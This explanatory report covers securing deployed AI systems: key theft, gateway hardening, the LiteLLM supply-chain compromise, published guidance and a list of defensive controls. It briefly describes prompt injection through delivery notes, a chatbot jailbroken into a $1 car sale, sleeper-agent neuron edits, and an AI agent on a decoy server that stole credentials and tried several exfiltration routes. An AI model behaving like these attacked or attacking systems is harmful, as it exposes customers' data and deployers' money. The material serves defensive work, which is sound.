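# Deploying AI systems securely, protecting them in use, and sharing what works

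## What has to be protected, and what companies exchange

An AI system in commercial use usually runs across several companies' computers. The model provider runs the model and offers access to it, a separate cloud host may own the machines it runs on, and a third company, the deployer, builds a product around the model and sells it to business customers, who connect their own software. Securing the system means protecting the servers, the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which outside software sends requests and receives answers, and any records and tools the model can reach.

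Protecting AI systems is mostly ordinary computer security. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies advised deployers to apply their existing security practices to AI systems, and warned that attackers may combine standard techniques with ones specific to AI. Criminals can resell monthly access to a model, for instance, and a rival developer can train on its answers. Many of these attackers target more than one company, so companies publish guidance for one another and share warnings confidentially.

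### One request, from the shop to the model and back

A hypothetical firm sells a customer-support assistant to 200 businesses. It rents its model from a provider and handles 500,000 requests a day, about six a second. The assistant can read order records and issue refunds of up to $100. One of these customers is a shop, and a shopper types into its help window that a kettle arrived broken.

The shop's software sends the message to the firm's API with a key, a secret string that identifies the shop. Anyone who has the key can send requests as the shop. The firm uses its own key to send requests to the model provider, and that key is much more valuable to a thief because it carries the traffic of all 200 customers. Stealing keys doesn't take much skill. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business Mandiant, as reported in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies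 with cloud bills* (2026), describe a group that collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. More often, the thieves got in with a stolen cloud credential.

A thief supplying a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, as many as the invented firm handles in a day, and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is roughly $2 a call, which suggests long requests to expensive models. Slower theft can also be expensive. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, reports that attackers used a key belonging to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for three weeks.

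The request next reaches the firm's gateway, a server that checks the key, applies limits, screens traffic and keeps logs. A gateway concentrates risk because it handles every customer's keys and messages. In one case in Google's findings, an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, software that routes requests to AI models, and turned ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. At the invented firm, a flaw like that could let an attacker with one shop's leaked key get into the other 199 accounts.

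Behind the gateway, the firm's application attaches its system instructions, the standing text that sets out the assistant's role and the refund policy. A shopper who extracts these instructions through conversation with the assistant learns what to say to get a refund. Input that makes a model do what its safeguards forbid is called a jailbreak. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, cites a related case in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), in which a customer manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

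The message and instructions then go to the provider's model. A thief would most like to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, because they contain the results of the computing power, data and research that went into them. The invented firm never holds the weights, so it cannot lose them. It does handle the model's output, which a rival developer can collect as training material. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider may hide that text from the caller. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers such transcripts the most valuable data for copying a model, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

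For the broken kettle, the model first outputs a request to look up the order. The firm's software runs the query and returns the record, which includes the shopper's name, address and purchases. A dishonest shopper may ask for someone else's record. An outsider may try prompt injection, planting text in a delivery note in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. An intruder may also bypass the assistant. In one intrusion in Google's findings, the attacker searched data warehouse tables for database credentials, administrator passwords and sensitive columns.

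At the refund step, the asset to protect is the power to act, and the most likely attacker is someone who wants the money. The $100 cap limits the size of each loss but not the number of losses. If one request in a thousand ended in a wrongful $100 refund, the losses would total $50,000 a day.

The answer goes back through the gateway to the shopper's screen, and a copy stays in the logs. Because the logs hold information such as names, orders, system instructions and refund decisions, there is good reason to follow the NSA's advice to encrypt outputs and logs as well as weights. A wrong answer can also cost a company money without an attack. CoSAI describes a Canadian ruling that required an airline to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares.

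### Who answers for which part

No single company controls this whole route. Microsoft tells users of its cloud that security responsibilities generally rest with whoever performs the task, which is sensible but leaves open who should have been performing it. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component, and works through a case very close to the invented firm's, in which a prompt injection gets past a support chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database:

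- The model provider answers for the base model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud host answers for isolating its tenants from one another, so that the damage stays contained.
- The application developer answers for checking input, and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident procedure ready.

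The invented firm does not fit neatly into one of those roles, because it buys a model as a platform and sells a finished service. It is accountable for the system instructions either way, since CoSAI assigns them to the customer on a platform and to the application developer in a finished service, and the firm is both. The duties of the "deploying organisation" are harder to assign. The shop knows which of its order fields are sensitive, while the firm decides which fields the assistant's lookup returns. Unless their contract specifies who classifies the fields, each may assume that the other has done it. CoSAI leaves penalties and remedies to contracts and regulation, so it does not fill a gap in the contract.

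The rule of one accountable party also has an exception for agents, which are models that take actions through tools. For the most independent agents, CoSAI has the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) instead makes an "Agent Owner" ultimately accountable for everything an agent does, and the owner cannot delegate that accountability. The invented firm is the natural candidate for Agent Owner of its refund assistant, though a shop might want some say because the refunds come out of its money.

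Settling all this in advance mainly saves time. Otherwise, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider its tenant, and the application team the limits of the model, which delays the repair.

But even when duties are clearly divided, one party's failure can harm the others. If the shop leaks its key, the firm owes the provider for the thief's requests, and a rival may be harvesting answers from the provider's model through what looks like a kettle shop's ordinary use. A flaw in the firm's gateway exposes the order records of businesses that made no mistake. A weakness in the provider's model affects every deployer that rents it. Even a company that runs no AI services can be billed for them. In several incidents that Mandiant investigated, the victim's AI services were off until attackers turned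 them on with stolen access keys.

### Practice, warnings, reports and help

Companies exchange good practice, threat information, formal incident reports and help during an incident. People often confuse these four things, which causes practical problems.

Good practice is general advice, such as how to store keys or what a gateway should log. It stays useful for a long time and can usually be public. The NSA guidance, for example, is labeled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone who receives it can share it freely. Threat information is more specific and goes out of date sooner, such as the network address someone is using this week to test stolen keys, or the wording of a jailbreak that worked yesterday. It also becomes much less useful once the attacker knows that defenders have it.

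The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers whose members agreed in March 2025 to share certain kinds of safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares information sharing with incident reporting and incident response. The paper counts lessons learned as part of information sharing, so the table has no separate column for good practice. The bottom row applies the comparison to a stolen key at the invented firm.

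| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
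| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |
| A stolen key | The firm warns other deployers about the thief's addresses and test requests | The firm notifies an authority, if the theft meets the legal definition of a reportable incident | The firm revokes the key, and the provider helps trace what the thief did with it |

The same theft can call for a response, a formal report and sharing with other companies all at once, and each has different requirements. A company has to respond quickly, even if it is partly guessing. A formal report needs facts that the company may not have yet, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. Sharing depends on trust, and the Forum expects companies to limit what they tell a sharing group if joining it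 could itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator. The Forum favors sending near misses and minor anomalies through voluntary channels and keeping formal reporting for events that meet a precise threshold.

The Forum's members would bear the burden of a broad reporting duty, so it is not surprising that they prefer a narrow one, but the distinction still seems right. Reporting the stolen key to a regulator by the deadline does not warn the next deployer the thief targets, and a reporting requirement does not give anyone the staff to respond.

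### Why companies share, and why they hold back

The case for sharing information is that attackers use the same methods, and often the same infrastructure, against one company after another. Google's researchers found that the trade in stolen access has split between groups that break in and groups that run services to pool and resell the access. In one case, the attacker registered a domain that imitated one of the victim's internal hosts and used it to funnel the company's access into a resale operation. Sharing such a domain may help other victims of the same operation. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool sold in criminal forums that runs on stolen keys, so a company whose keys are stolen pays for attacks on others.

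Model copying follows the same pattern. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based AI companies of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the models of four different developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Copiers usually gained access through APIs, cloud platforms, third-party resellers and proxy services, according to *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026) in the Russian security magazine Xakep. If a provider blocks a copier from its own API, the same traffic may move to a cloud reseller, where only the reseller can see who is paying. A warning could therefore help the next target, though counts of attacks don't measure how often warnings help.

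Companies have decent commercial and legal reasons for saying less than they know. If the invented firm tells rival vendors which of its 200 customers lost a key, they could try to win that customer. A detailed warning may also show what the firm knew and when, which a customer could use in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum finds that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or liability. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that AI companies have been cautious about cooperating against model copying because it could mean exchanging large quantities of user data or information they use to set prices, which could lead to prosecution under competition law.

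Sharing information can also teach attackers. People who steal keys already test them with requests small enough to escape notice. A general warning about this helps every defender and gives the thieves little new information, but a firm that published the exact request volume that triggers its alerts would show them how to avoid detection.

These objections apply more to some of the information a company might share than to the rest. Google and Mandiant could describe the thefts by method, sector, region and cost without naming any victims, and Help Net Security could report their account publicly. The invented firm could likewise share a thief's network address without mentioning the kettle shop. If the provider asked for the full logs of the thief's session, the firm would find those harder to share, because they would contain any order records the thief had read.

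## Choosing among the published guidance

Public guidance is the easiest kind of shared knowledge to use, because a company only has to read it. But there is now a great deal of it, and much of it is meant for companies very unlike the invented firm. The most useful documents for this firm are the UK's code of practice and the guidance on agents that six security agencies published in May 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more detailed material but hasn't finished the parts the firm needs.

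### How the guidance developed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in November 2023, and 19 international partners endorsed it. Several later documents build on it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA and its partners published in April 2024, expands the parts on deployment and maintenance. It is for organizations that run another company's model on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it excludes organizations that only use AI systems someone else has deployed. The invented firm is somewhere in between, because it doesn't run the model but does run a gateway and an API. The advice on storing weights is irrelevant to it, but the advice on gateways and APIs is sound for any company that has them. In May 2025 the NSA published *AI Data Security*, which covers the data that organizations use to train and operate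 AI systems. The firm trains nothing, so only the advice on data used in operation applies to it.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) fits the firm better. Its 13 principles follow a system from design to disposal, and each has a handful of short provisions. The provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the Code is voluntary, so even the requirements bind only companies that choose to follow it.

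The Code also divides the work by role. Developers create or adapt models and systems, System Operators deploy them, and Data Custodians control data permissions and integrity. The invented firm built a system around a rented model and runs it for its customers under contract, which makes it both a Developer and a System Operator. One system can have several Data Custodians, so the Code doesn't settle whether the shop or the firm should classify the order fields.

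The UK government wanted the Code to become an international standard, and it soon did. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification in April 2025. On December 8, 2025, ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. National standards bodies then had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

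A European Standard binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as support for the cybersecurity provisions of the EU AI Act, but a joint committee of two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act. ETSI has also published a document on assessing conformance and an implementation guide with worked cases, including a customer chatbot. A company will probably get more from the guide than from the standard.

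NIST has two relevant projects. The first, the Cyber AI Profile, applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft covers securing AI components, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI, and NIST took comments on it until January 30, 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for these documents may need both names.)

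The second project would help the firm more. NIST is writing "overlays", which are selections from SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls, adapted to particular uses of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including generative assistants and single agents, and the firm's refund assistant is both. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. So far it has released a concept paper and an annotated outline. The outline, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), deals with predictive AI and so covers neither assistants nor agents. NIST also plans to update its guide to incident response for AI and to examine how logging practices should change, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

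The security agencies were quicker to publish guidance on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) came out in May, co-written with the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of its scenarios closely resembles the invented firm. A company uses an agent to sort support tickets and look up accounts, and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing what it can access. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

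Two further documents appeared in October 2026. CISA and four allied agencies published advice on the consumption of tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, the agencies warn of "denial-of-wallet" attacks, in which someone runs up a victim's bill with complex queries or with loops that make a model reprocess its own output. The other document, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is for developers of the most advanced models, so the invented firm can skip it. It sets out ten voluntary practices for when those developers' agents act without instruction during training or testing.

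### OWASP, the Coalition for Secure AI and MOSAIC

Some guidance comes from outside government. OWASP, a nonprofit community best known for its ranked lists of common software flaws, runs two AI efforts, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. Its lists include a 2025 top ten for applications built on language models and a 2026 top ten for agents. These lists are a good way for a small team to learn what usually goes wrong.

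The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) works under OASIS Open, a nonprofit standards consortium. It launched in July 2024, and its founding sponsors include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google and IBM, according to TechTarget's *What is the Coalition for Secure AI*. It works in separate streams, and its *Mission and Scope* describes one on governing security risks and another on secure designs for agents. Between September 2025 and May 2026, CoSAI published papers on signing model files, incident response, the protocol that connects models to tools, identity management for agents, and the responsibility framework described earlier.

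CoSAI's sponsors know the subject well, but some of them sell the models and cloud services for which its framework divides responsibilities between provider and customer. A deployer should therefore check its contracts before accepting CoSAI's view of what the customer is responsible for.

The standards bodies review their drafts more widely and are slower as a result. ETSI consulted the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries before its specification became a European Standard. NIST posts drafts for public comment (45 days for the Profile) and discusses the overlays with outside participants in an open Slack channel. In the months when CoSAI issued those papers, NIST produced one preliminary draft and one outline. A firm with a product already on sale may still find CoSAI's faster, less thoroughly reviewed papers worth reading, if it treats them as advice from informed peers.

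So many groups publish guidance that the documents overlap, and eight organizations formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) to address this. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), the group took shape on April 21, 2026, at an invitation-only forum that the OWASP AI Exchange convened with a training organization. The fuller public launch followed in May. The charter members are both OWASP projects, CoSAI, NIST, the SANS Institute, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

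The Center for Internet Security complains in *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) that defenders spend time reconciling recommendations that often conflict. MOSAIC's members plan to agree on definitions first and then align their existing guidance. OWASP's *MOSAIC* project page also lists duplicate work and gaps as problems. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a note to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) explained that the group would use a GitHub repository under OWASP's open governance.

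MOSAIC has little power by design. Its participants stay fully independent and prefer light coordination to more committees, so no member has to change a document because another member disagrees with it. NIST is the only government agency among the charter members. ETSI, CISA, the NSA and the UK's cyber agency are absent, so MOSAIC cannot itself reconcile the two documents the invented firm needs most. It doesn't appear to have published any finished guidance yet.

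Companies also compare the guidance documents, sometimes with an interest in the result. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares Cisco's framework with those of OWASP, NIST and others on seven topics, and gives Cisco's framework full marks on all seven. It rates OWASP's coverage of tools and multiple agents as partial. The six agencies, which have no product to sell, similarly find that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, concentrate on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. They criticize this older OWASP list even though their own reading list includes OWASP's newer one for agents.

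### What each document covers

The table compares the government and standards documents as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Document | Written for | Legal force | Level of detail | APIs | Agents | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, deployment guidance (2024) | Organizations running another company's model themselves | Advice | Specific technical measures | Authentication, encryption, input checks | No separate treatment | Inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors |
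| UK government, Code (2025), and ETSI, EN 304 223 | Developers, operators and data custodians | Voluntary; the ETSI text is a European Standard | Short provisions, with a separate guide | Access controls and limits on use | Only the permissions the system needs | Logging required, analysis recommended |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, agent guidance (2026) | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Advice | Long lists of measures | Verified callers, authentication between agents and services | The whole document | Tool calls, reasoning, changes in privileges |
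| NIST, Cyber AI Profile | Any organization that builds or uses AI | Nonbinding preliminary draft | Outcomes and priorities | No focus area of their own | Included among AI systems | Part of the framework's "Detect" function |
| NIST, control overlays | Organizations that build, adapt or use AI | None yet; one outline issued | Individual controls, once written | No planned use case of their own | Two of the five planned use cases | To come from existing controls |

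### Agreements, conflicts and gaps

The published guidance is consistent on most of the basics. All of it treats AI security as a branch of ordinary computer security, and the agencies and the UK government want companies to give systems as few permissions as possible, keep logs, test before deployment and prepare for incidents. Recent attacks support starting with these basics. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The attackers worked faster and reached more targets, but they used the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before.

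The clearest disagreement is over whether the firm should run its assistant at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A $100 refund is arguably low-risk, since the shop can absorb the occasional mistake, but names, addresses and purchase histories are harder to call non-sensitive. If the firm followed the advice literally, it would cut off the assistant's access to order records, leaving it with little to do. Under the UK Code, the firm could keep the records connected if the assistant needs them and the firm has assessed the risk.

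The agencies don't quite hold to their own limit either. The same document recommends human approval, as well as agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect companies to go beyond the limit. It seems reasonable for the firm to keep the product and treat the limit as a strong reason to narrow what the assistant can see and do.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they let the system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify. If 1% of the firm's 500,000 daily requests lead to a refund, approving all 5,000 at a minute each would take about 83 hours of work a day, or ten full-time staff. The firm has to reserve human approval for unusual refunds and use software to limit the rest.

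The firm can't do all the monitoring the agencies recommend. The NSA recommends logging a model's intermediate states, and the agent guidance extends monitoring to internal reasoning, but a deployer can't log reasoning that its provider hides. The UK Code is more realistic because it recommends monitoring internal states only where this would help with security threats or later analysis.

The Code also has an odd gap. It requires System Operators to log what users and the system do ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyze the logs ("should"). A company could meet the requirement by storing years of records that nobody has looked at.

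None of these documents gives the firm specific limits. The UK government recommends limiting how fast callers can use a model but doesn't suggest a rate. The agencies want privileges kept to the minimum a task requires but don't explain how to find that minimum. This is understandable, since the right limit for a kettle shop would be wrong for a bank, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each company, including how long to keep logs full of customers' personal data.

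### Ten controls to start with

The firm needs a short list of controls it can put in place within a few months. The ten below address losses it could suffer, and they don't require it to own the model. Where possible, they rely on limits enforced by ordinary software, because a prompt injection may override an instruction to the model but can't raise a limit in the refund code. Later sections explain how each control works.

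1. Keep an inventory of keys, tools, data sources and outside components, with a named owner for each. The UK Code requires the inventory. The firm needs the names as well, because its contracts may not specify who decides which order fields the assistant can see.
2. Give every shop its own key, and require multifactor authentication that resists phishing for staff who administer the gateway. With separate keys, the firm can cut off a thief using one shop's key without disconnecting the other 199 shops.
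3. Cap each shop's requests and spending, and set a separate cap on the firm's account with the provider. The average shop sends 2,500 requests a day. If the Jet Night thief had been using one shop's key, a cap of 10,000 would have stopped the theft after about 2% of its calls. A thief with the firm's own key would bypass the shops' caps, which is why the provider account needs one too.
4. Patch the gateway promptly and expose as little of it to the internet as possible. CISA puts both measures at the top of its list of urgent actions, and a flaw in the gateway could affect every customer at once.
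5. Limit the order lookup to the shopper's own orders and to the fields the task needs, and check this on every request. In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, the attacker succeeded partly because the system had checked permissions only once.
6. Cap the total value of refunds per shop per day, and send anything above the cap to a person. The existing $100 limit covers only single refunds.
7. Screen what goes into the model, including text from order records and delivery notes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners expect input controls to mitigate common risks only partially, so the firm shouldn't let screening replace the limits on lookups and refunds.
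8. Log requests, answers, tool calls and permission changes somewhere the assistant cannot write to, and assign someone to act on the alerts. A stolen key can look like normal business until a person compares the traffic with what that shop usually sends.
9. Test the assistant again whenever the provider changes the model. The firm doesn't control the timing, so it should ask for advance notice in its contract. The UK government also recommends that developers offer preview access and versioned APIs, which would give the firm time to test.
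10. Write and rehearse an incident plan that includes a way to turn off refunds while the assistant keeps answering questions. If the only switch turns off the whole product for 200 customers, staff will hesitate to use it.

This list leaves out much of the published guidance. The firm trains no models, so it can ignore the UK provisions on documenting training data. It runs a single agent, so it doesn't yet need the agencies' measures on agents that approve one another's actions. If it started adapting a model using its customers' conversations, the training-data provisions and the May 2025 data guidance would become relevant.

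### Adoption, and whether checklists help

There is little published evidence that companies follow any of this guidance. The best-known figures come from the UK government's consultation between May and August 2024, in which 80% of respondents endorsed its plan for a code and a standard. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The Code gives these percentages without the number of respondents, and organizations that answer a consultation on AI security are probably more interested in the subject than most. They were also giving an opinion on a proposal, which is much easier than carrying it out.

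The other figures measure participation. ETSI reports that hundreds of organizations and government departments, from more than 20 countries, commented on the UK documents behind its standard. More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk. Many people evidently want a say in the guidance, but these numbers don't show how many companies have changed a setting because of it. ETSI's conformance document could eventually lead to audits that would measure this.

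Legal pressure may increase adoption before anyone measures it. Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs could use the nonbinding Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable care. If the invented firm lost customers' data, it would want to show that it had followed recognized guidance.

That prospect strengthens the old objection that checklists produce paperwork. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to prefer controls that generate documents, and some provisions make this easy. The UK Code lets an operator use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if it justifies the decision in writing, assesses the risk and adds other protections. A hurried company could treat all three requirements as paperwork, and complete it while leaving an administrator password in a public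 code repository.

The objection is a good reason to choose controls that someone can check by trying to break them. A tester at the invented firm can ask the assistant for a stranger's order, send requests with a revoked key, or push a test shop past its refund cap. Whether each attempt works doesn't depend on what the file contains. These tests also target the ordinary weaknesses that thieves have been exploiting, so fixing those weaknesses is likely to help even without a study comparing companies that do and don't follow the guidance.

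Testing is much less reliable for the model's own behavior. The six agencies acknowledge that current evaluation methods are so limited that it is "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. An assistant that resists a hundred hidden instructions may obey the next one, so the firm would be wrong to feel safe because it had ticked "tested for prompt injection" on a checklist. This is the main reason to put the caps on refunds and lookups in ordinary code, where they still hold after someone has fooled the model.

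Some of the paperwork is still worth having. An engineer who has to revoke a stolen key at night needs a record of which shop it belongs to and whom to call at the provider.

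## Preparing the servers and controlling who can call the model

A company should secure its servers before it issues any customer keys, because an attacker who gets into the gateway can steal all the keys at once. It has little time to do this once a server is online. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs tens of thousands of decoy servers that imitate commonly attacked software. In 2026 the median time before someone contacted a new decoy was 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024, and the fastest contact came after 87 seconds, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes these contacts as attacks, though some may have been only scans.

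AWS also counted about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026, and 6.2 million in the third. The main targets were servers that companies run themselves: model servers, gateways, and servers that connect models to tools. The attempts were on decoys, so the counts don't show how many real companies the attackers got into.

In May, Microsoft (2026) reported that some of its cloud customers had put AI services on the public internet with weak authentication or none, and that attackers had exploited these services to run their own code and steal credentials. In August, Microsoft (2026) described three AI systems that attackers had broken into. One was a LiteLLM gateway, where they searched the running software for secrets, copied data from its database and installed mining software. The three break-ins put model providers' keys, customers' keys and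 database logins at risk, and the invented firm's gateway holds all of these.

### Closing off the servers

The invented firm rents its main model but runs its own gateway and application. Suppose it also downloads a small open model to sort shoppers' messages by topic and runs that model on its own machine. Only the firm's application needs to reach that machine, so the firm can put it on a private network with no public address. The NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block every connection that isn't on the list. It also recommends running models inside hardened containers or virtual machines, so that an intruder who takes over the model's software doesn't also gain control of the rest of the computer.

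The gateway has to accept connections from the internet, but shops only need the route that takes their requests, so the firm can keep the administration page on its staff network. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* describes attackers trying default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed configuration files. The firm should check for these before the server goes online, and the checks are quick. AWS likewise advises companies to have authentication and network controls in place by then.

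Outgoing connections need an allow list as well. The gateway has to reach the model provider, the shops' order systems and the log store, and it has no reason to contact anything else. If malicious software collects the keys on the gateway, the firewall may stop it from sending them out, even when nobody has noticed the intrusion. This matters because thefts can be very quick. Sharma and Sedai (2026) reconstructed one from Microsoft's cloud records in *Breached in 86 seconds*. Credentials left a cluster of servers 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived on a machine running a model, and the attacker didn't need to exploit a known software flaw.

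The list should name exact addresses, because an attacker can send data out through a permitted service. A rule that allowed all traffic to a large cloud company, for example, would let an attacker copy the keys to their own account there. On one AWS decoy, an AI agent stole planted cloud credentials, tested them within ten seconds, and later tried five ways of getting data out, switching each time one failed.

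The firm should also restrict access to the cloud host's metadata service, an internal address where a server can request its own credentials. In Amazon's campaign, attackers tried to trick AI applications into making that request for them.

### Checking model files

Some model files can run code as they load, including files in Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to store models. A safetensors file stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. The firm should download the safetensors version of its sorting model and refuse to load any other format.

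It then has to check that the file is the one the publisher released. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. A hash copied from the same web page as the file is weak evidence, since anyone who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is stronger evidence because only someone with the publisher's private key can produce it. The NSA advises companies to keep the hash of each release in a secure vault and to inspect imported models in a separate development zone before using them.

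These checks can't detect harmful behavior that was already in the weights when the publisher signed them. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could turn a capable agent into a "sleeper" carrying a hidden payload. The hash would no longer match if an outsider made that edit after publication, but the file would pass every check if the publisher made it before signing. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits, so scanning may eventually help. For now, the firm has to rely on a publisher it has reason to trust, and it should give the sorting model as little access as possible.

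### Third-party packages and the LiteLLM theft

Packages can be more dangerous than model files because they are programs, and companies often install them automatically. On March 24, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index Python developers install packages from. They went live at 10:39 UTC and stayed up for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

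The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its automated build process and that attackers had already compromised. OSV's Python security advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), traces the malicious uploads to an access token exposed through Trivy. The attacker bypassed LiteLLM's official release process and uploaded straight to PyPI, so a developer who carefully read the source code on GitHub before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

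The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, settings where programs often keep API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looks official but doesn't belong to LiteLLM. A person skimming the logs could easily have missed that connection, but an allow list on the gateway's firewall would have blocked it.

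Accounts differ on what triggered the malicious code. According to the Python advisory, it ran when a program imported the package. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that this was true of version 1.82.7, but that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it. A company that installed 1.82.8 should therefore assume that its credentials were stolen, even if it never used the package.

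Automated systems install packages all day, so some could have installed LiteLLM during those forty minutes. A server that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, had about a 3% chance of doing so in that window, while one that fetched it every hour had a 67% chance. Some companies may also have received LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package they used depended on it. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded with Python's standard installer between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check, which allows a wide margin.

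Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs, were unaffected. Its developers had pinned the image's packages to exact versions, so it didn't fetch the new ones. The invented firm should pin its packages too, including the packages they depend on, and record the hash of each one so that nobody can swap the file behind a version number.

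A pinned package doesn't receive security fixes until someone changes the version. More than 70% of the AI exploits that AWS saw in 2026 were new to its data, and nearly half of those targeted flaws disclosed the same year. A reasonable compromise is to review and install security fixes the same day but hold routine updates for several days, during which other people may discover a malicious release.

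Since the attack, LiteLLM has begun signing its Docker images. It recommends getting the public key for checking them from a specific commit, because that copy can't change. The key is also available through release tags, which are easier to read but rely on GitHub's protections to stop someone from moving them. Signing the images wouldn't have protected people who installed from PyPI, but it lets the firm check the image it is most likely to use.

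### Keeping keys out of code

Developers also publish keys by accident, so thieves can get them without malicious packages. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted more than 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026). More than 1.2 million of them were for AI services, up 81%. Leaks of secrets for OpenRouter, which gives access to many models through one API, grew more than 48-fold.

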